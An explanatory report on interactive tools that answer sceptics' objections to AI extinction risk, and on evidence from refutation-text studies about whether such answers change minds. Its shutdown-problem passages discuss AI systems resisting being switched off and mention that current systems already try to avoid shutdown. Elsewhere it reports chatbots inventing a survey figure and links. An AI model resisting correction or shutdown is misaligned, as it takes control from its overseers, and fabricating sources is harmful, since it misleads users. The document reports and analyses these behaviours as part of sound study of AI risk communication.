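# Branching argument tools that answer a reader's own objection to AI risk: how they work and whether they change minds

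## What is a branching argument tool, and what would it mean for one to work?

A branching argument tool is a text or program that shows readers different arguments depending on which objections they pick or type. Some are websites with menus of prepared objections, and others are chatbots that write replies on the spot. Several make the case for existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Their makers expect sceptics to learn more from answers to their own objections than from a long essay that mostly answers other people's. They often make the stronger claim that such answers also change more minds, and for longer.

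### The argument and its objections

People who reject the case for AI risk reject it in different places. A leading version comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose six premises Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates in order to criticise them. They reduce to five plain steps:

1. Within a few decades people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act with great skill, and will have strong incentives to do so.
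2. Giving such a system the goals its builders intend is much harder than building one that merely looks good enough to deploy.
3. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. People will fail to stop them, and the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost control.
5. That loss would be an existential catastrophe.

Researchers call the idea behind step 3 instrumental convergence. Staying switched on and gathering resources will usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, so systems with very different goals may behave alike.

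The usual objection to step 1 is that such systems are too far off to worry about. One of the 22 sceptics Trötzmüller interviewed for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022) argued that machine learning captures statistical patterns and that we are no closer to finding the missing ingredient of real intelligence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer in *AI Survival Stories* that the danger does not require a superhuman mind, because millions of roughly human-level systems running much of the economy and the weapons would be enough.

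The objection to step 2 is that an AI will do what we ask. The stock reply is a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad suggested giving everyone tumours for this purpose to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, it refused for the right moral reasons. The objection to step 3 is that AI is a tool with no goals of its own, and the objection to step 4 is that we can switch it off. Few people dispute step 5, though some philosophers doubt that a future without humans would be worse.

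A very common objection is that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. This objection doesn't dispute any of the steps, so a tool that responds with more evidence for step 3 hasn't answered it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction, though they concede that some trade-offs are possible.

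Some AI experts share these objections. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 42% agreed that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and 35% that we can always turn them off. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and Field warns that views in this area go out of date within a few years. The figures are still good evidence that no single objection accounts for the disagreement.

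Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so a reader can multiply the probabilities. A reader who gives step 4 a 10% probability and four other steps 80% each gets a product of about 4%. Raising step 4 to 40% would bring the product to 16%, while raising one of the other steps to 95% would leave it below 5%. Step 4 is therefore a crux for this reader, a belief that would change the overall conclusion if it changed. Most of an essay that gives each step equal space would cover steps that can barely change this reader's conclusion.

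Real doubts are less independent of one another than the sum suggests. Field found that experts who thought we can switch AI off also tended to think that it will have no goals and that the risks are overstated. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software may concede a point about off switches without changing that view.

### How it differs from an essay, an FAQ and a map

A linear essay gives every reader the same arguments in the same order. It can still answer a series of objections, as Bengio does in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. A flat FAQ, such as PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, lists objections with replies. Readers can skip around, but each entry stops after one reply and doesn't address what a sceptic might say back.

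An argument map is a diagram or outline of claims, with the reasons for and against each attached. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is close to this, with numbered premises and a few counterarguments under nearly every argument. A map shows the whole dispute and lets the reader choose what to read, while a branching tool shows the main argument and only the replies to objections the reader picks. A tool with five steps, four objections to each step and two levels of reply to each objection would hold forty answers, and a reader with two objections would see four of them. This saves a lot of reading, but the author decides which objections to include, and a reader with a different one has no way to raise it unless the tool accepts typed questions.

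### One branch, three levels deep

Suppose the reader picks "we can just switch it off". The tool might first reply with the argument from AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off*. A system will usually fail at its goal if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Similarly, a parent with no fear of death would still fight off a killer to stay alive and protect their child. A capable enough system could resist shutdown by copying itself elsewhere or hiding its intentions. According to a footnote, some current language models arguably do accept correction, but the difficulty lies with powerful systems that pursue goals.

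The branch splits here because many readers will have a counterargument. An engineer may say that companies already sell kill switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt anything from a single request to a whole company account and blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to continue.

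A philosopher is more likely to argue, as Thorstad (2026) does in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, that staying on helps with any one goal, but a system may have many. If one of them is respect for what people want, a request to stop counts against carrying on. The request is also evidence, because if the people in charge urgently want the system off, something has probably gone wrong, and a system that cares about the outcome should take that into account. Thorstad's dog, for example, drops what it has found on a walk when told to, even though it would rather eat it.

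The third level has to answer these counters rather than repeat the first reply. The reply to the philosopher can be that the dog drops the thing because it cares what its owner wants, and that step 2 is about whether anyone can reliably build that care into a powerful system. Training shapes behaviour in the situations it covers, and it is unlikely to cover a shutdown request needed to prevent a catastrophe for humanity. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar formalise this worry by assuming that the system is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that fits its training. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible because models apply what they learn to new cases. For example, a model that has learned to leave other people's garden snakes alone will probably leave an albino snake alone too.

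The tool can answer the engineer with Swoboda and colleagues' argument that a superintelligent system would foresee the off switch. It could leave backups elsewhere, or embed itself so deeply in power grids and finance that shutting it down would do serious damage. But this reply assumes a system far more capable than the agents the product controls, so the tool should return an engineer who doubts that such systems are coming to step 1.

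So both third-level replies rely on another step of the argument. In this case, a tool built as a strict tree would assume what its reader doubts, so it needs links to the other branches. It also needs to let readers leave without going through another reply. *AI Safety Arguments* (Trötzmüller, 2023) presents an interactive guide in which readers mark whether they find a counterargument plausible and can move on to the next chapter at any time. A good tool would also tell departing readers what the remaining disagreement depends on, in this case whether a system can be very capable and still care too little about human wishes to honour an emphatic request. Readers who leave unconvinced have not necessarily misunderstood the argument. Thorstad, for example, would leave at this point because he concluded that the arguments about shutdown need substantial extra assumptions and evidence.

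### Four ingredients

The branch above combines several things that could each change a reader's mind. Comparing a whole tool with an essay can't separate their effects, so each needs its own comparison.

| Ingredient | What the reader gets | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering objections | The text raises an objection and replies to it | The same case with no objections in it |
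| Choice | The reader selects which prepared objection to see answered | The same answers, assigned at random |
| Tailoring | The answer fits the reasons this person gave | A prepared answer to the same general objection |
| Dialogue | Several turns, each responding to the last | One tailored answer, with no chance to reply |

A website with menus offers readers a choice of what to read and answers to their objections. A chatbot also answers objections, and it adds tailoring and dialogue, but it offers choice only in the loose sense that people can type what they like. Good results for chatbots are therefore not automatically evidence that menus work, even though both answer "your own" objection.

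Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, show how to test the features of such a bundle separately. They took AI dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories and removed or altered one feature at a time. In one condition the AI wrote a single tailored message instead of holding a conversation, in another it gave much shorter answers, and in another it had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Only the ban on evidence and reasoning substantially weakened the effect. Answer quality is therefore a fifth variable that underlies the other four, and any fair comparison of formats has to hold it constant.

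### Measuring a change of mind

The basic measure is how people rate a claim before and after using the tool. Costello and colleagues asked people before and after the conversation how confident they were in a statement, on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). For AI risk, the natural equivalent is the probability a person gives to an existential catastrophe, which many writers call p(doom).

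In a hypothetical test, 200 readers all give that number. Each then uses the tool or reads a page on an unrelated subject, depending on a coin toss, and answers again. The tool group's average rises from 10% to 16%, or six percentage points (a careless writer could report this as a 60% increase). The control group's average rises from 10% to 11%. The tool's effect is the difference between the two changes, which is five percentage points.

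The control group's ratings moved because people's answers vary from one time to the next. If a study recruits only people with extreme answers, some of them were extreme by chance that day, and their second answers will drift back towards the middle even if nobody persuades them. Costello and colleagues analysed only people who had rated their conspiracy belief at 50 or above, so in their second experiment a control group talked with the AI about firefighters, American medical care, or cats and dogs. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also uses chats on unrelated topics as a control. For example, a participant might rate the claim that social media make people stupid before and after a chat about whether dogs are better than cats. A study of AI risk sceptics without such a group would overstate the tool's effect, since people who start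 near zero can drift only upwards.

Effect size (d or g) makes results from different scales comparable by dividing the difference between groups by the standard deviation of the scores. A five-point difference gives an effect size of 0.25 if readers' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 0.5 if the standard deviation is 10. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The earlier conspiracy dialogues produced effects of 0.79 and 1.15, which Costello and colleagues call unusually large. Opinions on AI risk vary widely, with Field citing one researcher at 99% and another at effectively zero, so a given shift will produce a smaller effect size in a mixed sample than in one whose members mostly agree.

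Measuring retention requires a follow-up. If the tool group's lead over the control group falls from five points to three after a month, retention is 60%.

An average change in points also hides how the change was spread across readers. Five points could mean that everyone moved a little or that one reader in ten moved by fifty. The same evidence also moves readers by different numbers of points depending on where they start, which is why a commenter on AI Impacts' list wanted to score the arguments in odds. An argument that doubles the odds takes a reader from 50% to 67%, but takes a reader at 2% only to about 4%. A tool for firm sceptics may therefore change their odds substantially while moving them very few points.

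Costello and colleagues worried that people might give up a particular piece of evidence but still believe the conspiracy, so they removed that evidence from the statement people rated, and still found the effect. Similarly, a reader on the switch-off branch can accept that some systems would resist shutdown without changing their overall estimate of AI risk. A study should therefore ask about both the specific claim and the overall estimate.

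### Persuading, informing and finding the crux

Whether these numbers count as success depends on what the tool is for. A tool that aims to persuade succeeds when readers' stated risk probabilities move in the intended direction and stay there. One that aims to inform succeeds when readers can describe the arguments accurately, whatever they conclude from them. Even specialists could be better informed, since 63% of Field's experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard of it but knew no more. A tool that aims to help readers find their crux succeeds when they can say which step their view depends on and what would change it. Trötzmüller describes the 2023 guide in roughly these terms, as meant "not necessarily to convince" but to give readers a better understanding of their own perspective.

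A tool can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations corrected people's beliefs without making them better at judging the next claim alone. Conversely, a reader might follow the switch-off branch to the end, side with Thorstad and lower their risk estimate from 10% to 3%. That is a loss of seven percentage points if the aim is persuasion, but the reader now knows which question the disagreement depends on, which is the third aim.

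The maker's intentions don't determine a tool's effect. When Costello and colleagues instructed their AI to inform people instead of persuading them, belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about as much as when it was instructed to persuade. A guide whose makers say they don't want to convince anyone may still change readers' beliefs, and only measuring those beliefs would show whether it does.

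## Which tools of this kind exist for AI risk, and how do they work?

The tools for AI risk range from a guide based on interviews with researchers to a chatbot built to convince the public. A few contain hardly any arguments and ask readers for probabilities instead. The figures the tools' makers have published are mostly visitor counts, votes and self-ratings, which are weak evidence that anyone's beliefs changed.

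### A guide written from interviews

The guide that Lukas Trötzmüller and Vael Gates released in 2023 on the website AI Risk Discussions follows the branching pattern most closely. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and asked for their reactions to the arguments for risk. Trötzmüller interviewed 22 members of the effective altruism movement who doubted either those arguments or the importance of working on AI safety. Most of the guide's objections and counterarguments come directly from Gates's interviews. This is a strength, because writers who make up the objections themselves can easily pick the ones they find easiest to answer.

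The five chapters cover when generally capable AI will arrive, why AI systems don't always do what we want, what incentives they would have to seek power, how they might be dangerous, and whether to work on safety. A typical chapter works like this:

1. The reader reads a short argument and marks whether they agree.
2. A reader who disagrees chooses from a menu of objections.
3. Each objection links to a separate article with counterarguments, which the reader can skip.
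4. After the article, the reader marks whether the counterargument is plausible and returns to the start of the chapter.

The table of contents shows where the reader has agreed and disagreed so far. The last page compares the reader's answers with the average visitor's and shows comments people left along the way. Unlike the others, the chapter on how AI might be dangerous is a short interlude with no counterarguments.

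The guide has only one counterargument for each objection, with no second one for readers who reject it. In the switch-off example, the engineer with a kill switch and the philosopher with an obedient dog would both mark the counterargument as implausible and go back to the start of the chapter. Their votes would not show that they rejected it for different reasons, though they could explain those reasons in a comment.

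The votes are also a poor measure of persuasion. They record whether readers find a reply plausible, but readers give no earlier rating for comparison and no overall estimate of the risk. The average visitor is a poor basis for comparison too. Trötzmüller and Gates wrote the guide for AI researchers but first released it to effective altruists and people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend). If a reader is more sceptical than average, that mostly reflects who visits the site.

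Trötzmüller had reservations about the rigour of some arguments, and both makers worried that a few options followed by a lot of text might make some readers resistant. The technical side was more successful. They wrote the guide in a Google Doc with special codes, and their software turns the document into a website, so people with no web development experience could use the same system for other subjects. Arkose, a nonprofit that later hosted the guide, held calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025 and then closed for lack of funding.

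### AISafety.info's linked answers and chatbot

AISafety.info, also known as Stampy after its chatbot, is a much larger collection. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started it as an interactive FAQ for everyone from beginners to people who want to join the field. It aims to inform people about extinction risk without advocating any particular policy, according to AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* Where AI safety researchers disagree, the editors try to represent all the major positions.

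Volunteers and paid editors write the answers. When a reader opens a question, the answer unfolds on the page and related questions appear below it, so readers choose what to ask next. For example, AISafety.info's answer about the off switch introduces corrigibility, which means that a system works with human attempts to correct it. The answer adds that researchers don't yet know how to achieve this in goal-directed systems, even in simple cases.

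*Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a 2023 funding application from AISafety.info, lists several ways the project could do harm, including convincing people that AI will be very powerful without convincing them that alignment is hard. Free navigation makes this more likely, because a reader can open several answers about how capable AI will become (step 1 of the argument) and leave before reaching step 2. That reader might come away wanting to build powerful AI faster.

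According to the application, the collection had about 300 answers, with hundreds more in progress. Steven Kaas, who led the writers, reported 15,000 unique visitors in the previous 30 days, but warned that the number meant little for the longer term because the team had barely promoted the site. The figure is now about three years old, and it doesn't measure whether visitors changed their minds.

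The chatbot handles questions that the editors haven't answered. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, it shows a human-written answer if one matches the question. Otherwise, it searches a curated set of articles and blog posts for relevant passages, has a language model summarise them, and shows the summary with links to the sources. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Readers need the links to check the summary because, as the makers acknowledge, the chatbot sometimes makes things up.

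Some people wanted a more combative tool from the start. *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot*, a set of slides from April 2023, mentions a $5,000 bounty for a conversational agent that would take everyone on a speed run through "the bad alignment bingo", presumably the weak objections that come up repeatedly. By contrast, a chatbot that summarises sources can explain what corrigibility means, but it may not address a reader's particular reason for thinking that no company would release a dangerous system.

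There is little data on how people use the chatbot. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings* reviews screen recordings from early June to the beginning of August and reports that most of the early use came from developers testing the software. AISafety.info's undated funding appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, describes the team as a skeleton crew spending about $6,000 a month, half its usual rate. The appeal had raised $395 of the $40,000 it asked for.

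### A chatbot that sets out to convince

*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, 2025) presents a chatbot that tries to convince people that AI threatens humanity's existence ("x-risk-pilling" is slang for this). Mikhail Samin had been explaining the danger to people ranging from Uber drivers to the staff of members of parliament. Samin could usually tell from their questions which piece of information they were missing, and would then explain it in a way they would find intuitive. The chatbot, called whycare after its web address, is an attempt to automate this.

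A visitor enters their age and profession, then types a question or counterargument or picks a suggested one. A language model writes the reply, and the visitor can keep responding for as long as they like. For every reply, the model receives the same prepared material on AI safety, which runs to roughly 200,000 words (about 290,000 tokens). AISafety.info's chatbot instead looks up a few passages for each question. In the LessWrong discussion of *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people*, Samin argued that having all the material available makes this chatbot better at handling unusual questions. A developer of AISafety.info's chatbot replied that theirs had improved a lot on such questions but still wrote more densely than this one.

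The user's age and profession help the model choose explanations that suit the person, and give Samin's team data on which arguments work for which groups. The chatbot therefore tailors its answers to both the objection and the kind of person making it, so a good result for the whole chatbot wouldn't show which kind of tailoring had helped.

In practice, the conversation can read like an essay. One user asked a short question and got a long block of text, and another selected one prepared question and received answers to three. Samin called the length a known issue and said the team hadn't found a way to make the answers short and still valid. Samin also judged about a third of the responses "basically perfect".

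Both chatbots also ask little about what the reader thinks. The AISafety.info developer said that their team hadn't managed to make its chatbot curious about users' beliefs, and that whycare seemed to focus more on explaining and convincing than on understanding. Another user tested whycare by arguing that humanity is playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, not all six, and should stop because that is still a very dumb idea. The chatbot kept arguing that all six were loaded. A human explainer such as Samin or Trötzmüller would probably have noticed that the user already agreed about what to do.

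Samin shares the prompt only with some allied organisations, out of concern that someone could modify it to argue for anything. This is a reasonable precaution, but most outsiders therefore can't read the prompt or test how changing part of it affects the replies. They can only judge the replies themselves. One user caught the chatbot inventing a survey figure and links to go with it.

### What the whycare ratings show

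The chatbot asks users to rate how helpful its reply was, from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). When Samin announced the tool in October 2025, it had 24 ratings, with a median of 5 and a mean of 4.46. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, the nonprofit Samin runs, cites these numbers as proof that the approach works, interpreting them to mean that the average user moved nearly halfway to a complete change of mind.

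The ratings don't support that, because the question is about helpfulness but the top of the scale is about changing one's mind. Someone who learned something useful but changed no belief could have given a 5. A 0 is just as ambiguous. One person who gave it explained that they had already been convinced, and Samin later thought that most zeros came from effective altruists and people who already agreed. Samin also found it suspicious that a couple of AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, since they presumably had no doubts to overcome.

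With so few ratings, removing a single zero would raise the mean from 4.46 to about 4.65. The same median and mean could also come from a group in which twelve people gave 2 or less, twelve gave 8 or more, and nobody was near the halfway point where the average user supposedly ended up.

Nobody recorded what these people believed beforehand, and there was no comparison group that read an essay or chatted about something else. The ratings come straight after a reply, so they can't show whether any effect lasted a week. Visitors also choose whether to rate, which was Samin's main concern.

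On AIGSI × AISGF, a page shared with a partner organisation, the fund separates the ratings of people who came through advertisements and treats them as more representative. Samin reported that this group had the same median and a noticeably higher mean. Separating them is an improvement because it removes forum readers who already agree, but people who click on an advertisement about human extinction and then fill in a rating are still an unusual sample. The fund's other figures, such as a click-through rate of about 5% for its advertisements, show that it can attract readers cheaply, but they don't measure what happens to those readers afterwards.

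A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested a better measure, asking people before and after to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Anyone who added AI to the list, or moved it up, would count as converted. Samin liked the idea. The measure would still need a control group, because someone who has just spent ten minutes talking about AI is likely to think of it when asked about extinction, even if the arguments were bad.

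### Maps where readers set the numbers

Some tools let readers estimate the risk themselves instead of arguing for a particular view. At the 2026 AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work on research projects in teams, a group led by Sean Herrington built an online map of the debate about AI doom, laid out as a tree of possible futures. Readers assign their own probabilities to the branches, and the site uses them to calculate the overall chance of catastrophe.

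The reader first chooses a danger, such as existential catastrophe, and a time frame, such as 30 years. The tree then splits the future into worlds where AI makes the danger worse and worlds where it doesn't. The worlds where AI makes it worse split again by whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or several. Those with a single dangerous system split twice more, by whether the system has any internal model of the harm it is causing and whether it expects that harm or causes it by mistake.

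Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that we live in a world where AI makes the danger worse, and that within such worlds a single dangerous system and several are equally likely. The reader gives catastrophe a 20% chance in the single-system worlds, 10% in the others, and 2% in worlds where AI doesn't add to the danger. The site multiplies along each branch and then adds the results:

- One AI system: 80% × 50% × 20% = 8%
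- Several AI systems: 80% × 50% × 10% = 4%
- AI doesn't add to the danger: 20% × 2% = 0.4%

The total is 12.4%. If this reader became certain that no single system could ever cause a catastrophe, the total would fall only to 4.4%, because the other routes would remain. A sceptic may therefore correctly refute one story about how AI goes wrong and still have most of the others to answer. In Carlsmith's chain of premises, by contrast, a zero at any step makes the whole product zero.

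The site also calculates which estimates affect the total most. Raising the risk from several systems from 10% to 20% would add four points to this reader's total, while a ten-point increase in the risk in worlds where AI doesn't add to the danger would add only two, so the first question deserves more of the reader's time.

Another feature compares two people's estimates to find their cruxes. Suppose a friend accepts all but two of the first reader's numbers, giving catastrophe a 5% chance in the single-system worlds and 20% in the worlds with several. The friend's total is 10.4%, which is close to the first reader's only because their two disagreements nearly cancel. If the first reader adopted the friend's figure for several systems, their total would rise to 16.4% and the gap would triple. Two people can therefore come to agree on a point and end up further apart overall, which is a problem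 for any tool that measures progress by a smaller gap in p(doom).

The team wanted a structure that everyone could accept whatever their worldview, so the tree contains mathematical relationships and very little argument. This leaves out much of what people disagree about. None of the four splits concerns whether alignment will work or whether we can switch AI off. A reader who thinks we can switch AI off has to express this by lowering the probabilities at the ends of the branches, where nobody else can see the reason. Some early commenters saw little point in asking whether the AI knows what it is doing, and wanted questions about the difficulty of alignment and the speed of AI progress instead.

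One member built a tool, separate from the group's shared tree, that starts from the world AI acts on. It multiplies three probabilities: that dangerous conditions can be changed, that AI is powerful enough to worsen them, and that society can't correct them as fast as they get worse. With values of 90%, 80% and 20%, the result is about 14%. Readers also enter conditional probabilities in an older flowchart, *Map of AI Futures*, which divides outcomes into good, ambiguous and existentially bad and provides a link for sharing estimates.

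These maps hardly qualify as branching argument tools, since everyone sees much the same content. They are useful instead for showing readers where their own view comes from. The camp team experienced this while building the tree. It made them think about well-intentioned AI systems that cause disasters by mistake, which they came to consider significantly more likely than before.

### Answers attached to a book or an essay

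Other makers keep a linear argument and add branches to it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Each chapter ends with a QR code that leads to an online page of further answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Soares is president, announced the book's publication on 16 September 2025 in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025).

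The book contains the entire core argument, and the online pages answer common questions about each chapter and add details that the book leaves out. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that these pages are not meant to be read from end to end, and invite them to submit any question that is missing. Readers of the book therefore see the whole case before choosing objections, while visitors to Trötzmüller and Gates's guide choose objections as they go. The book's order avoids the problem of readers who see only step 1, but it relies on sceptics getting through a chapter before their objections are answered.

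A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the online resources extensive but still finds the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer thinks the argument depends on open questions, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Anthony Aguirre's interactive version of the essay *Keep the Future Human* gives much shorter answers. Its answer about the off switch, *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, is three brief paragraphs long (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks). Aguirre compares future AI to social media and the internet, which nobody can simply turn off now, and adds that today's systems already try to avoid shutdown in the right circumstances. The comparison is a good reply to the engineer because it doesn't require a superintelligent system that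 schemes to survive, but it does little to explain why a system would resist shutdown, which is what the philosopher wants to know.

### How the tools compare

| Tool | Who writes the objections | Menu or free text | Who gets the last word | What the makers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trötzmüller and Gates's guide | Mostly the AI researchers Gates interviewed | Menu, plus comments | The guide has the last argument, and the reader then votes on it | Agreement and plausibility votes |
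| AISafety.info's answers | Editors and volunteers | Menu of linked questions | The editors | Visitor numbers |
| AISafety.info's chatbot | The reader | Free text | The chatbot | Screen recordings of use |
| whycare | The reader, with some suggestions | Free text | The chatbot, for as long as the reader continues | Ratings after replies |
| AI Safety Camp map | Nobody, as readers enter only numbers | Sliders on a fixed tree | The reader | None known |
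| Online answers to the book | The authors and MIRI's staff | Menu, plus submitted questions | The authors | None known |
| Aguirre's interactive essay | Aguirre | Menu | Aguirre | None known |

In nearly every tool that contains arguments, the final reply comes from the side worried about AI risk, partly because people who take the risk seriously built the tools. Sceptics such as Thorstad have made their case in ordinary papers, which a worried reader has to read from the beginning. The same design would work just as well in reverse, with a tool that asked worried readers which step they found most convincing and then argued against it. The closest thing to a two-sided version is the EA Crux Project, an AI safety wiki organised around cruxes, which collects the strongest arguments on each side. Its makers belong to the AI safety community and say that it is not neutral.

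Free text gives readers more control over the subject, so a visitor to whycare can raise an objection that no editor thought of. Visitors can also reply to the chatbot's answers, but it always answers again, so they can have the last word only by closing the page. The makers can't tell whether someone who closes the page was convinced, was annoyed or left for an unrelated reason.

Several of the tools depend on a few people and very little money. AISafety.info was still adding material in 2026, and the Alignment Research Feed lists a new answer from 26 February on representation theorems, a topic in decision theory. Samin's fund, whose staff receive no salary, still promotes whycare and is asking for donations to expand it. The book's pages still invite questions, and the AI Safety Camp group planned further posts about its map. Trötzmüller and Gates's guide, which has the most carefully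 sourced objections, has lost the organisation that maintained it.

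## Does answering an objection work better than making the case without it?

Nearly all of these tools assume that an argument works better when it raises the reader's objection and answers it. Since the 1980s, educational psychologists have tested a similar assumption by comparing two versions of a science text, only one of which mentions a common mistake. On average, people learn modestly more from the version that mentions it. But these studies mostly concern mistakes that science can settle, unlike many objections to AI risk.

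### How a refutation text works

A refutation text states a mistaken belief, says it is wrong and explains the correct account. Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, give the example of the peregrine falcon, which many people think is on the US government's endangered species list. It isn't, because the last subspecies was removed in 1999. Studies usually compare refutation texts with expository texts, which in this case would report the 1999 removal without mentioning the mistaken belief.

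A refutation text about AI could begin by stating the belief that a machine would resist being switched off only if it wanted to survive. The writer would then deny this and explain why almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on. Someone who read only the explanation might agree with every sentence without noticing that it contradicts their own belief.

The leading account of why it helps to mention the mistake is the Knowledge Revision Components framework, developed by the psychologists Kendeou and O'Brien. It has four steps:

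1. The reader has the old belief in long-term memory, and no text can erase it.
2. Reading about the mistake brings the old belief to mind, and the correction follows so closely that the reader holds both ideas in mind together.
3. The reader can then notice that they conflict.
4. The reader connects the new explanation to what they already know. From then on the two ideas compete whenever the subject comes up, and the reader's knowledge has changed once the new one wins.

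On this account the old belief loses influence but never disappears, so it could return if the new explanation fades from memory.

### How large the advantage is

Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons from 33 studies, with 3,869 participants, and found that refutation texts beat the alternatives by g = 0.41. This puts the average refutation reader ahead of about 66% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.45 in the 18 comparisons where the two texts differed in length by less than 10%, so extra length doesn't explain it.

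The true figure may be lower, because studies with disappointing results may be less likely to appear in journals. Journal articles averaged 0.45 and dissertations 0.11. A statistical correction for missing studies reduced the overall effect to 0.28. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, searched more widely for unpublished work and found a smaller gap between published studies (0.39) and unpublished ones (0.31).

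Danielson and colleagues reviewed 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 and reduced inaccurate ones by 0.38. The effect did not reliably vary with any of the 26 features the team tested, including the topic, the readers' education, the style of the text and the delay before the test.

The effect of refutation texts varies widely between studies, although the researchers conclude that the texts work consistently. The 95% prediction interval, the range where the effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.53 to 1.26. If the effects follow a bell curve, the refutation text would do worse than the plain one in about one new study in five. Some refutation texts clearly work better than others, and nobody knows why, so the makers of an AI risk tool would have to test each answer.

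The effect of refutation was 0.36 in studies that excluded people who already had accurate beliefs and 0.38 in studies that didn't. This doesn't fit the reasoning behind branching tools, which try to match answers to readers because a refutation should help most when the reader holds the mistaken belief. However, the effects may be similar only because researchers choose very common mistakes, which most participants hold anyway.

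A refutation text is also linear, because every reader gets the same text. Danielson and colleagues left out studies in which students had discussions with a teacher, another student or a tutoring program. Their results support putting objections and answers into a text, which an essay like Bengio's can do as easily as a website with menus.

Only four of the studies resemble a visit to a website, in that they took place outside a course and with no person in authority present. Their average effect was 0.24 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) measured by scores after reading, but 0.58 measured by change since a pretest.

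### What happens after two weeks

Most of these studies use a single topic and test readers once. Mason and Geller (2025), in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, had 95 students judge six common misconceptions true or false before reading about them, straight afterwards and two weeks later. The students read refutation texts about three of the misconceptions and expository texts about the other three. The two versions of each text were nearly identical, except that the expository one left out the statement about the misconception.

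| Share of misconceptions judged true | Before reading | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Expository text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

The refutation texts reduced belief by 40 percentage points and the expository texts by 26. Two weeks later, 32 and 21 of those points remained, about 80% in both cases. Mentioning the mistake made the change larger, even after two weeks, but didn't make it fade more slowly. Makers of branching tools often claim that answering objections changes minds both more and for longer, but this experiment supports only the first part.

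Schroeder and Kucera's figures also show no sign that the advantage disappears over time. It was 0.39 in studies that tested readers on the same day and 0.43 in studies that waited eight days to a month. But these were different studies with different texts, so they can't show how much any one group of readers forgot.

Mason and Geller also asked students how surprising and confusing each text was. Among students who had believed a misconception, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale nearly tripled the odds of giving it up immediately after reading. Confusion made no difference. This fits the idea that readers have to notice a conflict, but surprise accounted for less than a fifth of the refutation texts' immediate advantage, going by Mason and Geller's coefficients.

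Another experiment, by Lithander and colleagues, is harder to reconcile with Kendeou and O'Brien's account. According to *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, a review of attempts to correct false beliefs about the brain, some readers saw a myth followed only by the words "This statement is false", while others also got an explanation of about 56 words. The denial alone worked just as well, and the effects lasted similarly at one week and one month. If a new explanation has to compete with the old belief, the readers who got no explanation should have done worse.

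They may simply have trusted the researchers. That would be little help with AI risk, because a sceptic has no reason to accept a denial without an explanation from a campaigner's website.

### Charged subjects

Danielson and colleagues expected refutation texts to work less well on controversial topics, but the effect was larger on those (0.46) than on others (0.39). This is less reassuring than it seems, because their controversial category includes zoology and cognitive psychology as well as climate change and evolution. Danielson's team chose water fluoridation for a separate experiment because it is less politically charged than climate change or evolution, according to Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* (2024).

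Results on charged topics also depend on what is measured. *Roles of Grain Size and Emotions in Conceptual Change* compares an ordinary text about climate change with versions that added an analogy, a refutation or both. Immediate knowledge gains were similar for all the texts, but readers of the three modified versions gave deeper explanations. *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts* also reports that readers of refutation texts did no better on true-or-false questions but gave better answers to open-ended ones. An AI risk tool could therefore improve people's understanding of the argument without changing how many agree with it.

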